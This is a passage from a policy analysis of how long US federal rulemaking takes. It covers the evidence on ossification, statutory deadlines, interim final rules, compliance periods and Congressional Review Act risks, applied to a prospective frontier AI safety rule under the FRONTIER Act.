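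The Interior Department's records support part of this account. Before 1976 the department finished about 90% of its rules within a year of the proposal, compared with 65% afterward. But Yackee and Yackee doubt that the change did much harm. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period and finalized 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% before. Fewer than 1% of its final rules took five years or more.

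With the extra time, the public also got longer documents and fuller responses to its comments. The average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and the average final rule from 849 to 4,014. In a 1959 rule, the Park Service responded to public comments by saying that it had considered all relevant matters. In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words in response to comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park, across from the White House.

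Pierce replies that the Interior study measured the wrong period, because it started at the proposal and courts have made the stage before that the hardest. Judges may reject a final rule that differs too much from the proposal or relies on data the public never saw, so an agency has to nearly finish its rule before proposing it. The study also covered mostly routine rules, while Pierce applies the ossification argument only to costly, disputed ones, of which agencies issue about 100 a year.

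Both objections are strong. But Pierce goes too far when he uses the EPA figures to suggest that most of the Interior rules actually took six to eight years. A rule on toxic emissions probably needs much more preparation than one on park signs. He also argues that the period before 1976 is a poor baseline because the courts had already slowed rulemaking by then. That is hard to reconcile with the department's records, which show its rules becoming slower at about the time when, by his own account, the Supreme Court was removing some of the obstacles.

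The evidence that procedure causes the delay is weaker than the evidence that important rules are slow. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covers all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural constraints may speed up rules at first, although the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) describes a study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, a study of 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies concluded that judges did not significantly impede the agencies' goals.

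These findings don't settle the question either, because agencies may never propose rules they expect courts to strike down, and a count of proposals would miss those rules. The most recent evidence comes from the states, where agencies face many of the same constraints. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders and found that state agencies still issue many rules. But a survey of officials is a weak test of how long any particular rule takes.

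The most costly rules seem to have become slower to finish, according to Public Citizen's data. Those finished in 2001 had taken 1.4 years on average, and those finished in 2015 had taken 3.4. Part of this increase is probably because the group appears to have counted only rules begun since 1996. A rule finished in 2001 could therefore have taken at most about six years, while one finished in 2015 could have taken 20. The 1996 cutoff explains less of the increase from 2.0 years in 2013 to 3.4 in 2015. At OSHA, the average time for a standard rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

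Political priority seems to matter at least as much as procedure. The Cato study counted 61 major final rules under Dodd-Frank and the Affordable Care Act by the end of 2012, little more than two years after Congress passed the two laws. Agencies wrote some of these as interim final rules, but most of the usual requirements still applied. The count leaves out rules agencies put off, such as the one on small-business lending data. An agency with hundreds of rules to write can rush the ones its leaders care about and neglect the others.

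### A realistic figure for an AI safety rule

The best single estimate for a first-of-its-kind rule on frontier AI safety is about four years from when staff start work, assuming Congress sets no deadline. That is close to GAO's average for 16 significant rules and to Public Citizen's 4.4 years for rules that began with an advance notice, which an agency new to a subject has good reason to publish. The notice may not cause much of the delay, because agencies may use it for the hardest rules, as Legal Planet points out. An AI rule would probably be among the hardest with or without a notice.

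The Cato study's median of 13 months would be far too short an estimate for an AI rule, because it includes many rules that agencies had written before in some form. An AI office would have no earlier rule to revise. It would have to decide how to test a model, what counts as a dangerous result and how much a precaution costs, and experts disagree about all of these. Developers would also release new models during the drafting, so the staff might have to redo some of the analysis. The Commerce Department's average of 1.9 years is also a weak guide, since it comes from 13 rules, few if any of which could have resembled an AI rule.

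A frontier AI rule would probably take less time than OSHA's average of almost eight years. It would apply to a handful of large companies, so the office could consult all of them and would have little to study about small businesses. A statute would also have settled that the government should regulate, which removes one reason for a long preliminary stage.

The content of the rule could change the estimate by a year or more. A rule that only requires developers to publish safety plans or report accidents might take two and a half to three years, because the office could write it without deciding how safe a model must be. CISA's long-delayed rule on reporting cyberattacks shows that even this could be optimistic, but CISA had to write definitions for companies in many industries, which is much harder than writing them for a few AI developers.

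## Do deadlines and emergency procedures make rules arrive sooner?

When Congress sets a deadline for a rule, the agency finishes about 100 days sooner on average, but usually still misses the deadline. An agency that skips the proposal and comment period can save well over a year, though only certain rules qualify. Congress can most reliably make a duty begin on time by writing into the statute what happens if the agency is late.

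### How much difference a deadline makes

Congress sets deadlines for only about 8% of rules, according to *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008). Most of these deadlines apply to a handful of agencies, and EPA alone had more than 600 between 1987 and 2003. Many give the agency 12 to 24 months, so the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines would be relatively short.

The 100-day saving comes from the same study, which compared rules with and without deadlines. The average rule in the study took 511 days, so a deadline cut the time by roughly a fifth. But the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* notes that agencies met only 27% of the study's deadlines. On average they finished 386 days after the deadline, or 508 days for significant rules.

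The true effect could be larger or smaller than 100 days. Congress tends to set deadlines for important rules, which are slow to write, so a simple comparison would understate the effect of deadlines. But agency leaders might have hurried some of those rules anyway. Gersen and O'Connell also found that agencies with deadlines more often issue interim final rules, so part of the time saved may come from skipping public comment.

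Lavertu and Yackee seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines* (2012). According to a summary in Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (2015), they argue that deadlines increase delay because agencies set overly optimistic target dates and then miss them. Both findings can be true if "delay" means lateness against a plan. Suppose an agency with no deadline plans to take 24 months and does. With a deadline, it plans to take 12 months and takes 21, so the rule is nine months late but still arrives three months sooner than it would have without the deadline.

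Atherley's own count for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more favorable to agencies. He found that they met 46% to 51% of their deadlines from 1995 to 2014. He counted interim and direct final rules as finished, gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when a date was vague, and left out many cases with poor records or delays caused by lawsuits.

Other groups have counted deadlines under particular laws or in particular years. GAO examined EPA's duties under the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, and Public Citizen examined rules with deadlines in 2011. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, tracked deadlines under the Affordable Care Act, and the law firm Davis Polk tracked those under Dodd-Frank.

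| Count | Deadlines covered | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gersen and O'Connell | Rules from 1988 to 2003 | 73% |
| Atherley | Rules from 1995 to 2014 | 49% to 54% |
| GAO, 2005 | 338 actions under the Clean Air Act | 76% |
| Public Citizen, 2012 | 159 rules with deadlines in 2011 | 78% |
| American Action Forum, 2012 | Affordable Care Act | 47% |
| Davis Polk, 2013 | 279 Dodd-Frank deadlines that had passed by July 2013 | 62% |

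Congress set many deadlines at once in Dodd-Frank, and regulators missed 172 of the 279 in Davis Polk's count. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu 2025) cites a House committee's tracker that listed only 224 of more than 400 rules as written by May 2023. Many of the rules had no due date, so the tracker doesn't show how many deadlines were missed. Critics blamed the agencies, while the agencies and some legislators said Congress had allowed too little time. Both may be right, but when several agencies together miss most of their deadlines, the deadlines were probably unrealistic.

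Agencies can also miss deadlines because they start late. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) looked at 20 orders from Congress for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write rules. The FAA began work within six months on about 60% of them but took at least five years to begin on a quarter. Once it formally started a significant rule, it took a median of two and a half years to finish, and six of the 29 rules it finished took 10 years or more.

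In 1996 Congress gave the FAA 16 months to finish each significant rule after the comment period closed. The agency missed that limit in more than half of its projects. The limit also didn't cover the years before a rule was proposed, when much of the delay arose.

*Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, which studies rules with deadlines between 1995 and 2012, argues that whether an agency meets a deadline depends partly on its staffing and its leaders' ability to get the rule through politically. *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) starts from the idea that Congress trusts agencies with more power when the president is from the same party. From January 2027 the parties will share power, so a Democratic Congress would be setting deadlines for a Republican administration that might not want the rules.

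### What a court can do about a missed deadline

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a person can ask a court to compel an agency to issue a delayed rule if a statute requires it. Wording that the agency "shall" issue the rule is usually enough, but "may" is not. The person suing must also show that the delay injured them. Atherley points out that Congress is often the only party harmed by a missed deadline, and in practice Congress can't sue.

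Suits over delay are very hard to win if the statute has no deadline, according to Open Casebook, a collection of free law texts. Most courts weigh six factors, and the length of the delay matters most. They tolerate less delay when people's health is at risk. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that OSHA's three-year delay on a rule for ethylene oxide, a dangerous chemical, was too long. It ordered the agency to propose a rule within 30 days. A year later the court accepted a five-year delay in a dispute over telephone charges.

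A missed deadline makes a lawsuit over delay much easier to win. Appeals courts covering much of the West hold that judges must then order the agency to act. The D.C. Circuit still weighs the six factors, and in 1991 it declined to enforce a 180-day limit on reviews of generic drugs. The FDA was behind on all its applications, so an order would only have moved one company to the front of the line and everyone else back a place.

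A court that rules against an agency can set a new deadline and monitor progress, but it can't write the rule. Judges can hold officials in contempt for defying an order, though they very rarely punish those officials.

Enforcing a missed deadline takes years, because someone first has to sue. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos 2023) describes a case in which an environmental group sued EPA six years after a deadline had passed. The judge called the delay "egregious" and set new dates. In another case, a law signed in January 2011 required the FDA to issue several food safety rules by 2012. An advocacy group sued in August 2012 and won the next year, but the first major rules did not appear until September 2015, more than three years late.

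Agencies take court deadlines more seriously than those set by Congress. Atherley found that they met nearly 80% of court deadlines, compared with about half of Congress's. Part of the difference is probably that court deadlines are more realistic. A judge sets them after hearing how far along the agency is, and the agency has often agreed to them in a settlement, as the CFPB did with its lending rule.

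### Fallback clauses

Congress can write a *hammer provision* into a statute, which sets a default that takes effect automatically if the agency misses its deadline. Nobody then has to sue and prove that the delay was unreasonable.

In 1984 Congress told EPA to decide within 32 months whether companies could keep putting certain hazardous wastes on or in the ground. If EPA missed the deadline, the law would ban the practice. Companies then had a strong reason to want the rule finished, since nearly any rule would suit them better than a ban.

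A 1990 food labeling law set a milder default, making the FDA's proposed rules binding if it didn't issue final ones within 24 months. Congress has also withheld part of some transportation offices' budgets until they finished a rule. The GENIUS Act's fallback date instead puts the law into effect whether or not the rules exist.

These clauses seem to work better than ordinary deadlines. The FDA substantially met the 1990 deadline, although it habitually missed others. But a case study of that law found that the agency neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time for some scientific questions. The evidence is thin because Congress rarely uses such clauses.

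Choosing the default is hard. Wu notes that if Congress knew what the rule should require, it might have written that into the law. A ban is easy to write, but it could do great harm if the agency is late for a good reason. A proposed rule can become binding only if the agency has published one. A starting date alone works if companies can follow the statute without a rule, such as when the statute tells them to publish a safety plan, but it does little if they must pass a test that the agency hasn't designed.

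### Rules without a proposal

An agency can save more time by issuing a final rule without proposing it first. In the previous section's 44-month schedule for a significant rule, research, drafting and White House review of the first version take 24 months, so an agency that could publish at that point would save 20 months. With good cause, it could also skip the 60-day wait for major rules.

Agencies that claim good cause to skip public comment tend to call it "impracticable" when time is short, "unnecessary" for technical corrections or rules whose content Congress has already fixed, and "contrary to the public interest" in emergencies. A statutory deadline is not good cause by itself, but courts have accepted it as good cause when the deadline was very tight and the statute especially complicated.

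GAO found that agencies published 1,177 major rules from January 20, 2013, to January 20, 2025, and that 128 of them, or 11%, were interim or direct final rules with no earlier proposal. The Small Business Administration issued 31 of the 116 interim rules, more than any other agency. That agency and the departments of Health and Human Services, Agriculture and Veterans Affairs issued about two-thirds of the interim rules. Agencies could cite several grounds for issuing the same rule without a proposal.

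| Legal ground | Interim final rules that cited it |
|---|---|
| Good cause, for any reason | 82 |
| Good cause: contrary to the public interest | 75 |
| Good cause: impracticable | 53 |
| Good cause: unnecessary | 13 |
| A statute other than the Administrative Procedure Act | 53 |
| Exemption for grants, loans, benefits, contracts and public property | 11 |
| Exemption for military and foreign affairs | 3 |

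Most of these rules were unlike a safety rule for AI developers. Agencies issued 55 of them in response to COVID-19, and 30 set the terms of emergency loans to small businesses. Congress had told the Small Business Administration to write the loan rules without the usual notice, and the agency released the first one within a week of the law's passage in March 2020. Businesses have little reason to sue over a rule that lets them borrow money. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued no more than 10 major rules a year without a proposal.

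A rule on surprise medical bills is a closer comparison, because it put new duties on companies. Congress passed the law in December 2020, to take effect in January 2022. Four agencies published an interim rule in July 2021, less than seven months after the law passed. The agencies said they might have finished an ordinary rule by January, but that insurers and hospitals would then have had no time to prepare.

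Agencies that skip the proposal can still take public comments. They asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules after issuing them, and received some on 109. But 64 of the rules had no later final version, so GAO couldn't tell whether the comments on them made any difference. GAO did not judge whether the agencies' reasons for skipping the proposal were legally sound or measure how much time the agencies saved.

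The other 12 rules were direct final rules, 11 of them from the Energy Department under a special procedure for energy and water conservation standards. Each time, the agency also published an ordinary proposal in case a serious objection forced it to withdraw the rule, but none did. This procedure suits subjects on which industry and its critics already agree, and they don't yet agree on how to test frontier AI.

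The military and foreign affairs exemption is also narrower than it sounds. In July 2019 the Trump administration issued an interim rule that denied asylum to most migrants who reached the southern border through another country. The administration claimed good cause, arguing that advance notice would set off a rush to the border. It also claimed the foreign affairs exemption, because it was negotiating with other governments over migration.

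Timothy Kelly, a federal judge in Washington, rejected both arguments and struck down the rule in June 2020. He found too little evidence that a rush would have occurred, and held that the exemption covers only rules that clearly and directly involve the conduct of international relations. By then the government had applied the rule for much of a year. An agency can therefore bring a rule into force early by unlawfully skipping required steps, but people who have to comply can't count on the rule lasting.

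Export rules, such as the Commerce Department's interim rule on AI chips of November 2026, fit the foreign affairs exemption much more easily than rules on how an American company tests its models. An AI agency would probably also struggle to claim an emergency without a recent accident or attack. Congress could remove the doubt by authorizing an interim rule in the statute, as it did for the small-business loans.

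Agencies may soon use these shortcuts more often to remove rules. In April 2025 Trump told them to skip notice and comment when repealing rules they considered unlawful, where the good cause exception allowed it.

### Writing rules with AI

Some agencies have begun using AI to write or repeal rules. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had built a tool to identify regulations for repeal. The housing department and the CFPB had already used it. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Gemini, Google's AI model, and had already used AI to help draft an aviation rule. Officials hoped to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days.

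AI could shorten the steps that consist mainly of reading and writing. In the 44-month schedule, drafting takes nine months, and answering comments and revising the rule takes about 15, excluding the second OIRA review. If AI halved both, the total would fall to 32 months. AI could group similar comments, find the ones that raise a new point and draft replies. This would help most with rules that attract huge numbers of comments, such as one interim rule in GAO's review that received more than 120,000.

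Other steps would take as long as before. The public would still need time to read a proposal, and OIRA could still use its 90 days for each review. AI can summarize existing research, but it can't substitute for an experiment that hasn't been done or a visit to a workplace.

Even the saving of 12 months is probably optimistic, because officials spend much of the drafting time deciding what the rule should require and getting approval. The FAA's experience supports this. In 1998 it introduced a computer system to track its rules and committees to settle disputes, but its median times rose over the next three years. GAO found that the agency had only partly carried out its reforms. Managers still left hard policy questions until late and kept several layers of internal review, so rules drafted faster would have reached them sooner and then waited.

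AI could also create work for agencies. Companies and advocacy groups can use the same tools to write longer comments, and the agency has to answer any important point they raise. Staff would have to check that a draft does not cite nonexistent studies or overlook a serious objection, because either mistake could give a court a reason to reject the rule.

### What speed costs

Agencies in a hurry tend to analyze their rules less well. *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis* found that, for rules on health care and homeland security, statutory deadlines and top-down orders reduced agencies' ability and incentive to analyze economic effects well. Emergencies have a similar effect. Only 18 of the 55 pandemic rules in GAO's review (33%) included information on costs and benefits, compared with 93% of the interim rules issued before the pandemic.

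To meet deadlines, agencies also move staff away from rules that have none, such as the CFPB's small-business lending rule. A deadline for an AI rule might therefore delay another rule the same department is writing, and the 100-day average does not include that delay.

Courts seldom go easier on an agency because it was rushing to meet a deadline. Wu searched for federal appeals cases that mentioned both a statutory deadline and the usual test for whether a rule is reasonable, and only two of the 103 cases suggested that a court might be more lenient for that reason. Gersen and O'Connell had earlier written that some courts do relax their review, but if Wu is right, an agency can't rely on such leniency.

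If a court strikes down a rule and the agency has to repeat the comment period and everything after it, the delay would be about 20 months, going by the 44-month schedule. Rushing to save 100 days is therefore worth the risk only if it raises the chance of losing in court by less than about 16 percentage points. This calculation is rough, because a rule may bind companies for years before a court rejects it, and judges sometimes leave a flawed rule in force while the agency repairs it.

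Wu proposes to change that trade-off by having Congress promise lighter court review, or none, to an agency that finishes on time. This would suit an agency that wants to write the rule but has too few staff to prepare for every possible lawsuit. But courts would then catch fewer bad decisions. Wu concedes that the approach may never be appropriate if Congress and the agency strongly disagree about what the rule should do.

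## How long before companies must comply, and what can delay or undo a finished rule?

After an agency publishes a final rule, the law requires it to wait only 30 or 60 days before the rule takes effect. Companies usually get much longer to comply with a costly rule, often several years. That gives opponents time to delay or undo the rule through the courts, Congress, a new president or the agency that wrote it.

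### The 30-day and 60-day waits

The Administrative Procedure Act sets the 30-day minimum, which an agency can shorten for good cause. The minimum also doesn't apply to a rule that lifts a restriction, since companies don't need time to prepare for that.

The 60-day minimum for major rules comes from the Congressional Review Act of 1996, whose sponsors wanted Congress to be able to reject an expensive rule before companies spent money complying with it.

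Agencies often don't allow the required 60 days before a major rule takes effect. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) examined the 462 major rules that agencies issued during the Biden administration. For 119 of them, or 26%, the agency set an effective date less than 60 days away without claiming an exception. For another 82, the agency claimed an exception, usually good cause. Of the 119 rules, 43 allowed less than 30 days, and some of those 43 reached Congress only after their effective dates.

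Much of the problem is clerical, because the 60 days can't start until both chambers have received the rule. Both require paper copies, and the House also requires an ink signature. The House counts a rule as received when its parliamentarian's staff stamp it, so if a courier leaves a copy at the Speaker's main office, the House records it late. An agency that allows exactly 60 days from publication therefore often falls short. The Energy Department allowed 60 or 62 days for nine rules, and seven of them missed the minimum. It allowed at least 75 days for eight others, and all eight met the minimum.

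The Department of Health and Human Services issued 53 of the 119 rules. Congress requires many of the department's Medicare payment rules to take effect on fixed dates, and these rules are so long that the Federal Register has needed weeks to publish them.

If an agency doesn't observe the minimum waiting period before a rule takes effect, the error seldom helps a company, because the Congressional Review Act limits lawsuits and most courts have refused to hear claims under it. The error matters even less if the company has years to comply.

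### Why companies need longer

Carmakers choose a model's sensors and brakes years before they sell it. A rule on record-keeping may require new software that works with suppliers' and customers' software. If a rule requires an audit, someone has to write the audit standard, which was one reason for the delays under Sarbanes-Oxley. Small firms have fewer specialists and fewer sales to spread the cost over, so agencies often give them later dates or exempt them.

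An agency can also phase a rule in. In late 2024 NHTSA, the federal auto safety agency, issued new requirements for event data recorders, which store what a car was doing just before a crash. A year later NHTSA (2025) proposed applying them to 25% of a carmaker's vehicles from September 2028, with the share rising by 25 percentage points each year to reach 100% in September 2031. A carmaker with four equally popular models could then redesign one each year instead of all four at once.

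### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. The 2021 infrastructure law ordered the Transportation Department to set a minimum standard for these systems but let it choose the starting date. NHTSA published the rule on May 9, 2024. Cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark.

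NHTSA proposed to apply most of its automatic braking requirements after three years and all of them after four, according to JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles. The final rule gave carmakers more than five years, until September 1, 2029, and small manufacturers an extra year. In Carrier Management (2024), David Harkey, who heads a safety institute funded by insurers, called the long wait unnecessary. By late 2023, 20 carmakers had put some form of automatic braking in at least 95% of their new vehicles.

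The carmakers replied that existing systems could not meet the new standard. In June 2024 they petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, and the agency made minor changes that November. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office. In February his administration asked the court to pause the case, and the court agreed, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

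On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 1, 2031. It had tested 2025 models and found that their braking systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). NHTSA also worried that carmakers would have to stop selling models that fell short, according to its notice as quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*.

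The tests show that the standard is demanding. They are weaker evidence about whether carmakers can meet it in 2029, because the 2025 models were designed before they had to comply. NHTSA had estimated that each year the rule would save at least 360 lives and cost $354 million, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report. Safety advocates oppose the delay.

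FenderBender's headline, *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, is premature. The 2029 compliance date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule that changes it.

### Tracing contaminated food

The food safety law of January 2011 required the FDA to propose record-keeping rules for high-risk foods by January 2013. The FDA missed that date, an advocacy group sued, and a court ordered the agency to propose the rules by September 2020, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Delays FSMA 204 Traceability Rule Compliance Date by 30 Months*.

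The FDA published the final rule on November 21, 2022, and gave companies until January 20, 2026, to comply. Companies that grow, pack, ship or sell the listed foods must record where each batch came from and where it went, and must normally give the FDA those records within 24 hours of a request.

Few companies expected to be ready, according to FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025). Distributors struggled to get batch codes from suppliers and pass them on to shops, and many companies' data systems couldn't exchange the information. Investigators generally start at the shop and work backward, so they can lose the trail if one company in the chain fails to pass on its records. The FDA therefore rejected a phased start and proposed in August 2025 to move the date for everyone to July 20, 2028.

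Congress then used a spending law to stop the FDA from enforcing the rule before that date, according to the FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*.

The FDA's central estimates are that the delay would save companies about $800 million over 20 years but cost the public about $1.35 billion in lost benefits, mainly from slower responses to outbreaks. The true loss is probably smaller, because the estimate appears to assume that companies would otherwise have complied on time. Both estimates also have very wide ranges.

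The rule may still change before 2028. In October 2026 the FDA proposed not to enforce it against restaurants and shops with food sales of $250,000 to $1 million a year, according to National Law Review's *FDA Proposes Enforcement Discretion for Small Retailers and Restaurants* (2026). Smaller businesses were already exempt. The FDA also scheduled a meeting for November 6 to discuss changing the requirement to trace each batch.

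The table gives the times for both rules in months. The count for the braking rule starts on June 4, 2021, when Representative Peter DeFazio introduced the infrastructure bill. The count for the food rule starts on March 3, 2009, when Senator Dick Durbin introduced the food safety bill, whose text Congress later enacted through a different bill.

| Clock | Automatic braking | Food tracing |
|---|---|---|
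| Congressional clock | 5.4 | 22.0 |
| Agency clock | 29.8 | 142.6 |
| Compliance clock, original date | 63.8 | 38.0 |
| Compliance clock, later date | 87.8, if NHTSA adopts it | 68.0 |
| Lead time, later date | 122.9 | 232.6 |

### What can delay or cancel a finished rule

| Cause | Usual delay |
|---|---|
| Court stay | Until the case ends, often a year or more |
| Vacatur (cancellation by a court) | Permanent unless the agency writes a new rule, which might take about 20 months |
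| Disapproval by Congress | Permanent unless Congress passes a new law |
| New president's freeze | About 60 days |
| Postponement by the agency | One to three years |

**Courts.** A company that sues over a rule can ask the court for a *stay*, which suspends the rule while the case continues. Judges grant one if the company will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory couldn't repair. A stay may protect only the companies that sued, as several stays of the small-business lending rule did.

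A court that finds a rule unlawful usually vacates it, sometimes within months. On April 23, 2024, the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule banning most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival. A judge in Texas struck down the ban on August 20, about two weeks before it would have taken effect.

Other cases take years. In December 2018 the Department of Agriculture issued a rule on labels for genetically modified food. It exempted refined ingredients in which tests can't detect modified genes, and let companies disclose the information through a QR code or text message. Advocacy groups and organic food retailers sued in July 2020. A district court upheld most of the rule in 2022, but an appeals court rejected the exemption and the QR code and text message options in October 2025, according to National Law Review's *Timeline for Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Bioengineered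 Food Disclosure Standards*.

In August 2026 the district court canceled the exemption and the two disclosure options, effective January 1, 2028, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Sets January 2028 Deadline For Changes To Key Elements*. The delay gives the department time to write replacements, but until it does, companies can't tell whether they need new labels.

Two Supreme Court decisions in the summer of 2024 made rules easier to challenge. One of them, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, ended the courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. If an AI law required developers to prevent "catastrophic" harm, and the agency applied the word to large-scale fraud, a judge who read the word more narrowly could strike down that part of the rule. Congress can reduce this risk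 by stating in the law that the agency may define the term. The judge would then mainly check whether the agency stayed within the power Congress gave it and explained its choice.

The usual time limit for suing over a rule is six years. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, the Supreme Court held that the six years start when the rule first injures the company suing, even if the agency issued it long before. Corner Post, a truck stop that opened in 2018, could therefore challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. By the same logic, an AI company that starts up in 2035 could challenge a 2030 rule until about 2041. Congress can prevent this by setting a shorter limit that runs from the date of the rule, as it has for vehicle safety standards.

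Neither decision delays a rule by itself, and it is too early to measure how many more rules agencies will lose because of them.

**Disapproval by Congress.** The Congressional Review Act also lets Congress cancel a rule with a joint resolution. The resolution needs only a simple majority in each chamber, and senators can't filibuster it. After the president signs it, the rule is void, and the agency can't issue another in "substantially the same" form unless a new law allows it.

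Presidents normally veto attempts to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the procedure works mainly after the White House changes parties. By GAO's count, Congress has used it to overturn 42 rules since 1996, nearly all within about a year of such a change.

Congress can use this faster procedure only for a limited time after it receives a rule. But if the rule arrives during the *look-back period*, when fewer than 60 working days remain in the session, the next Congress gets a new period to act. Only days when the House or Senate formally meets count as working days, so the look-back period starts months before the session ends. It started in mid-June in 2016 and in the second half of August in 2020 and 2024.

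The first rule canceled this way was a workplace standard on repetitive strain injuries. OSHA published it in November 2000, after about ten years of work, and it took effect on January 16, 2001, four days before George W. Bush became president. He signed the resolution canceling it that March, and OSHA has never issued a replacement.

**A new president's freeze.** Since 2001, all presidents who took over from the other party have ordered a freeze on their first day in office. Agencies must hold back unpublished rules, and they delay or consider delaying the effective dates of published rules that aren't yet in effect.

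The 2025 freeze barely affected the braking rule, which had been in effect since July 2024. It applied only to the amendments of November 2024, which were due to take effect on January 27. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) delayed them until March 20. But a freeze also gives new officials time to decide which rules to postpone for longer or repeal.

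**Postponement by the agency.** An agency normally has to use notice and comment to change a compliance date, and courts have struck down attempts to suspend rules indefinitely without doing so. A postponement is still much easier to write than the original rule. The FDA, for example, took comments on its food-tracing delay for only about a month.

Besides the braking date, NHTSA has proposed later dates for three vehicle rules that it finished in the last four months of the Biden administration. The first covers event data recorders. The second covers the points where seat belts attach, and NHTSA would move its date for heavy vehicles from September 2027 to September 2030. The third covers the anchors for child seats, and NHTSA would phase in its requirements over four years instead of three. Manufacturers had asked for changes to the last two rules and might have won some of them under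 any president, but new officials had less reason to defend dates that their predecessors had chosen.

### The calendar for a law passed in 2027

Agencies finish many of their biggest rules when those rules are easiest to delay or undo. GAO found that agencies issued two and a half to three times as many economically significant rules in the last 120 days before a new president took office as in the same months of other years. Outgoing officials generally say they are finishing long-planned work.

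Trump can't run for a third term, so a new president will take office in January 2029. These are the dates that matter for a rule under a law passed in 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| About June to August 2028 | The look-back period starts. Nobody can be sure of the exact date until Congress adjourns |
| November 6, 2028 | Last day to publish a major rule with a 75-day wait that ends by inauguration |
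| November 7, 2028 | Voters elect the next president and Congress |
| November 21, 2028 | Last day to publish a major rule with a 60-day wait that ends by inauguration |
| January 3, 2029 | The new Congress meets |
| January 20, 2029 | The new president takes office and can order a freeze |
| About March 21, 2029 | Postponements of 60 days end |
| About May 2029 | The Senate can no longer use the faster procedure against most rules from the look-back period |

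If Trump signed an AI law on July 1, 2027, the agency would have about 11 months to finish its rule before the earliest likely start of the look-back period. That is possible for a simple rule or an interim final rule, but very fast for a new rule on AI safety. With a 180-day deadline, like those in the FRONTIER Act, the rule would be due in late December 2027. If it were as late as the average significant rule with a deadline, it would come out in May 2029, four months after the inauguration. At the more realistic pace of four years, it would come out in mid-2031. A rule that late would avoid the look-back period, but the next president's appointees would decide what it required.

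The risk to a rule from late 2028 depends on the election. Disapproving it would take majorities in both chambers and a president willing to sign the resolution. If Democrats won the presidency and both chambers, they could cancel a Trump administration rule they considered too weak. But that would leave no rule in place and restrict what the agency could write next, so they might prefer to have the agency amend the rule.

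Finishing a rule early doesn't fully protect it either. NHTSA published the braking rule three months before the look-back period began in 2024, and the rule took effect well before the freeze. The new administration could still propose a delay because carmakers didn't have to comply until 2029. An AI rule published in May 2028 would be much safer with a compliance date in December 2028 than in 2031. By the time a new president took office, developers would already have paid for much of what the rule required and would have less to gain from a delay.

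## How long would the leading federal AI bill take?

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act by mid-2027, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks by mid-2028, even if the government had written no rules by then. Outside experts would probably not have to start judging the largest developers' precautions before 2029. That duty could be delayed into the 2030s because it depends on a new office that the bill does not fund. The bill's ban on certain state rules would apply from the day the president signed it.

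### From a draft in June to a rewrite in November

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Five days after the release, Trahan told reporters that something needed to happen that year but that she couldn't speculate on how long it would take, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

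The sponsors then split the draft by committee jurisdiction. They updated the commerce parts and introduced them on July 23 as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, according to Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*. Two more members from each party joined them. A narrower bill needs fewer committee chairs to cooperate, but the House still referred this one to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

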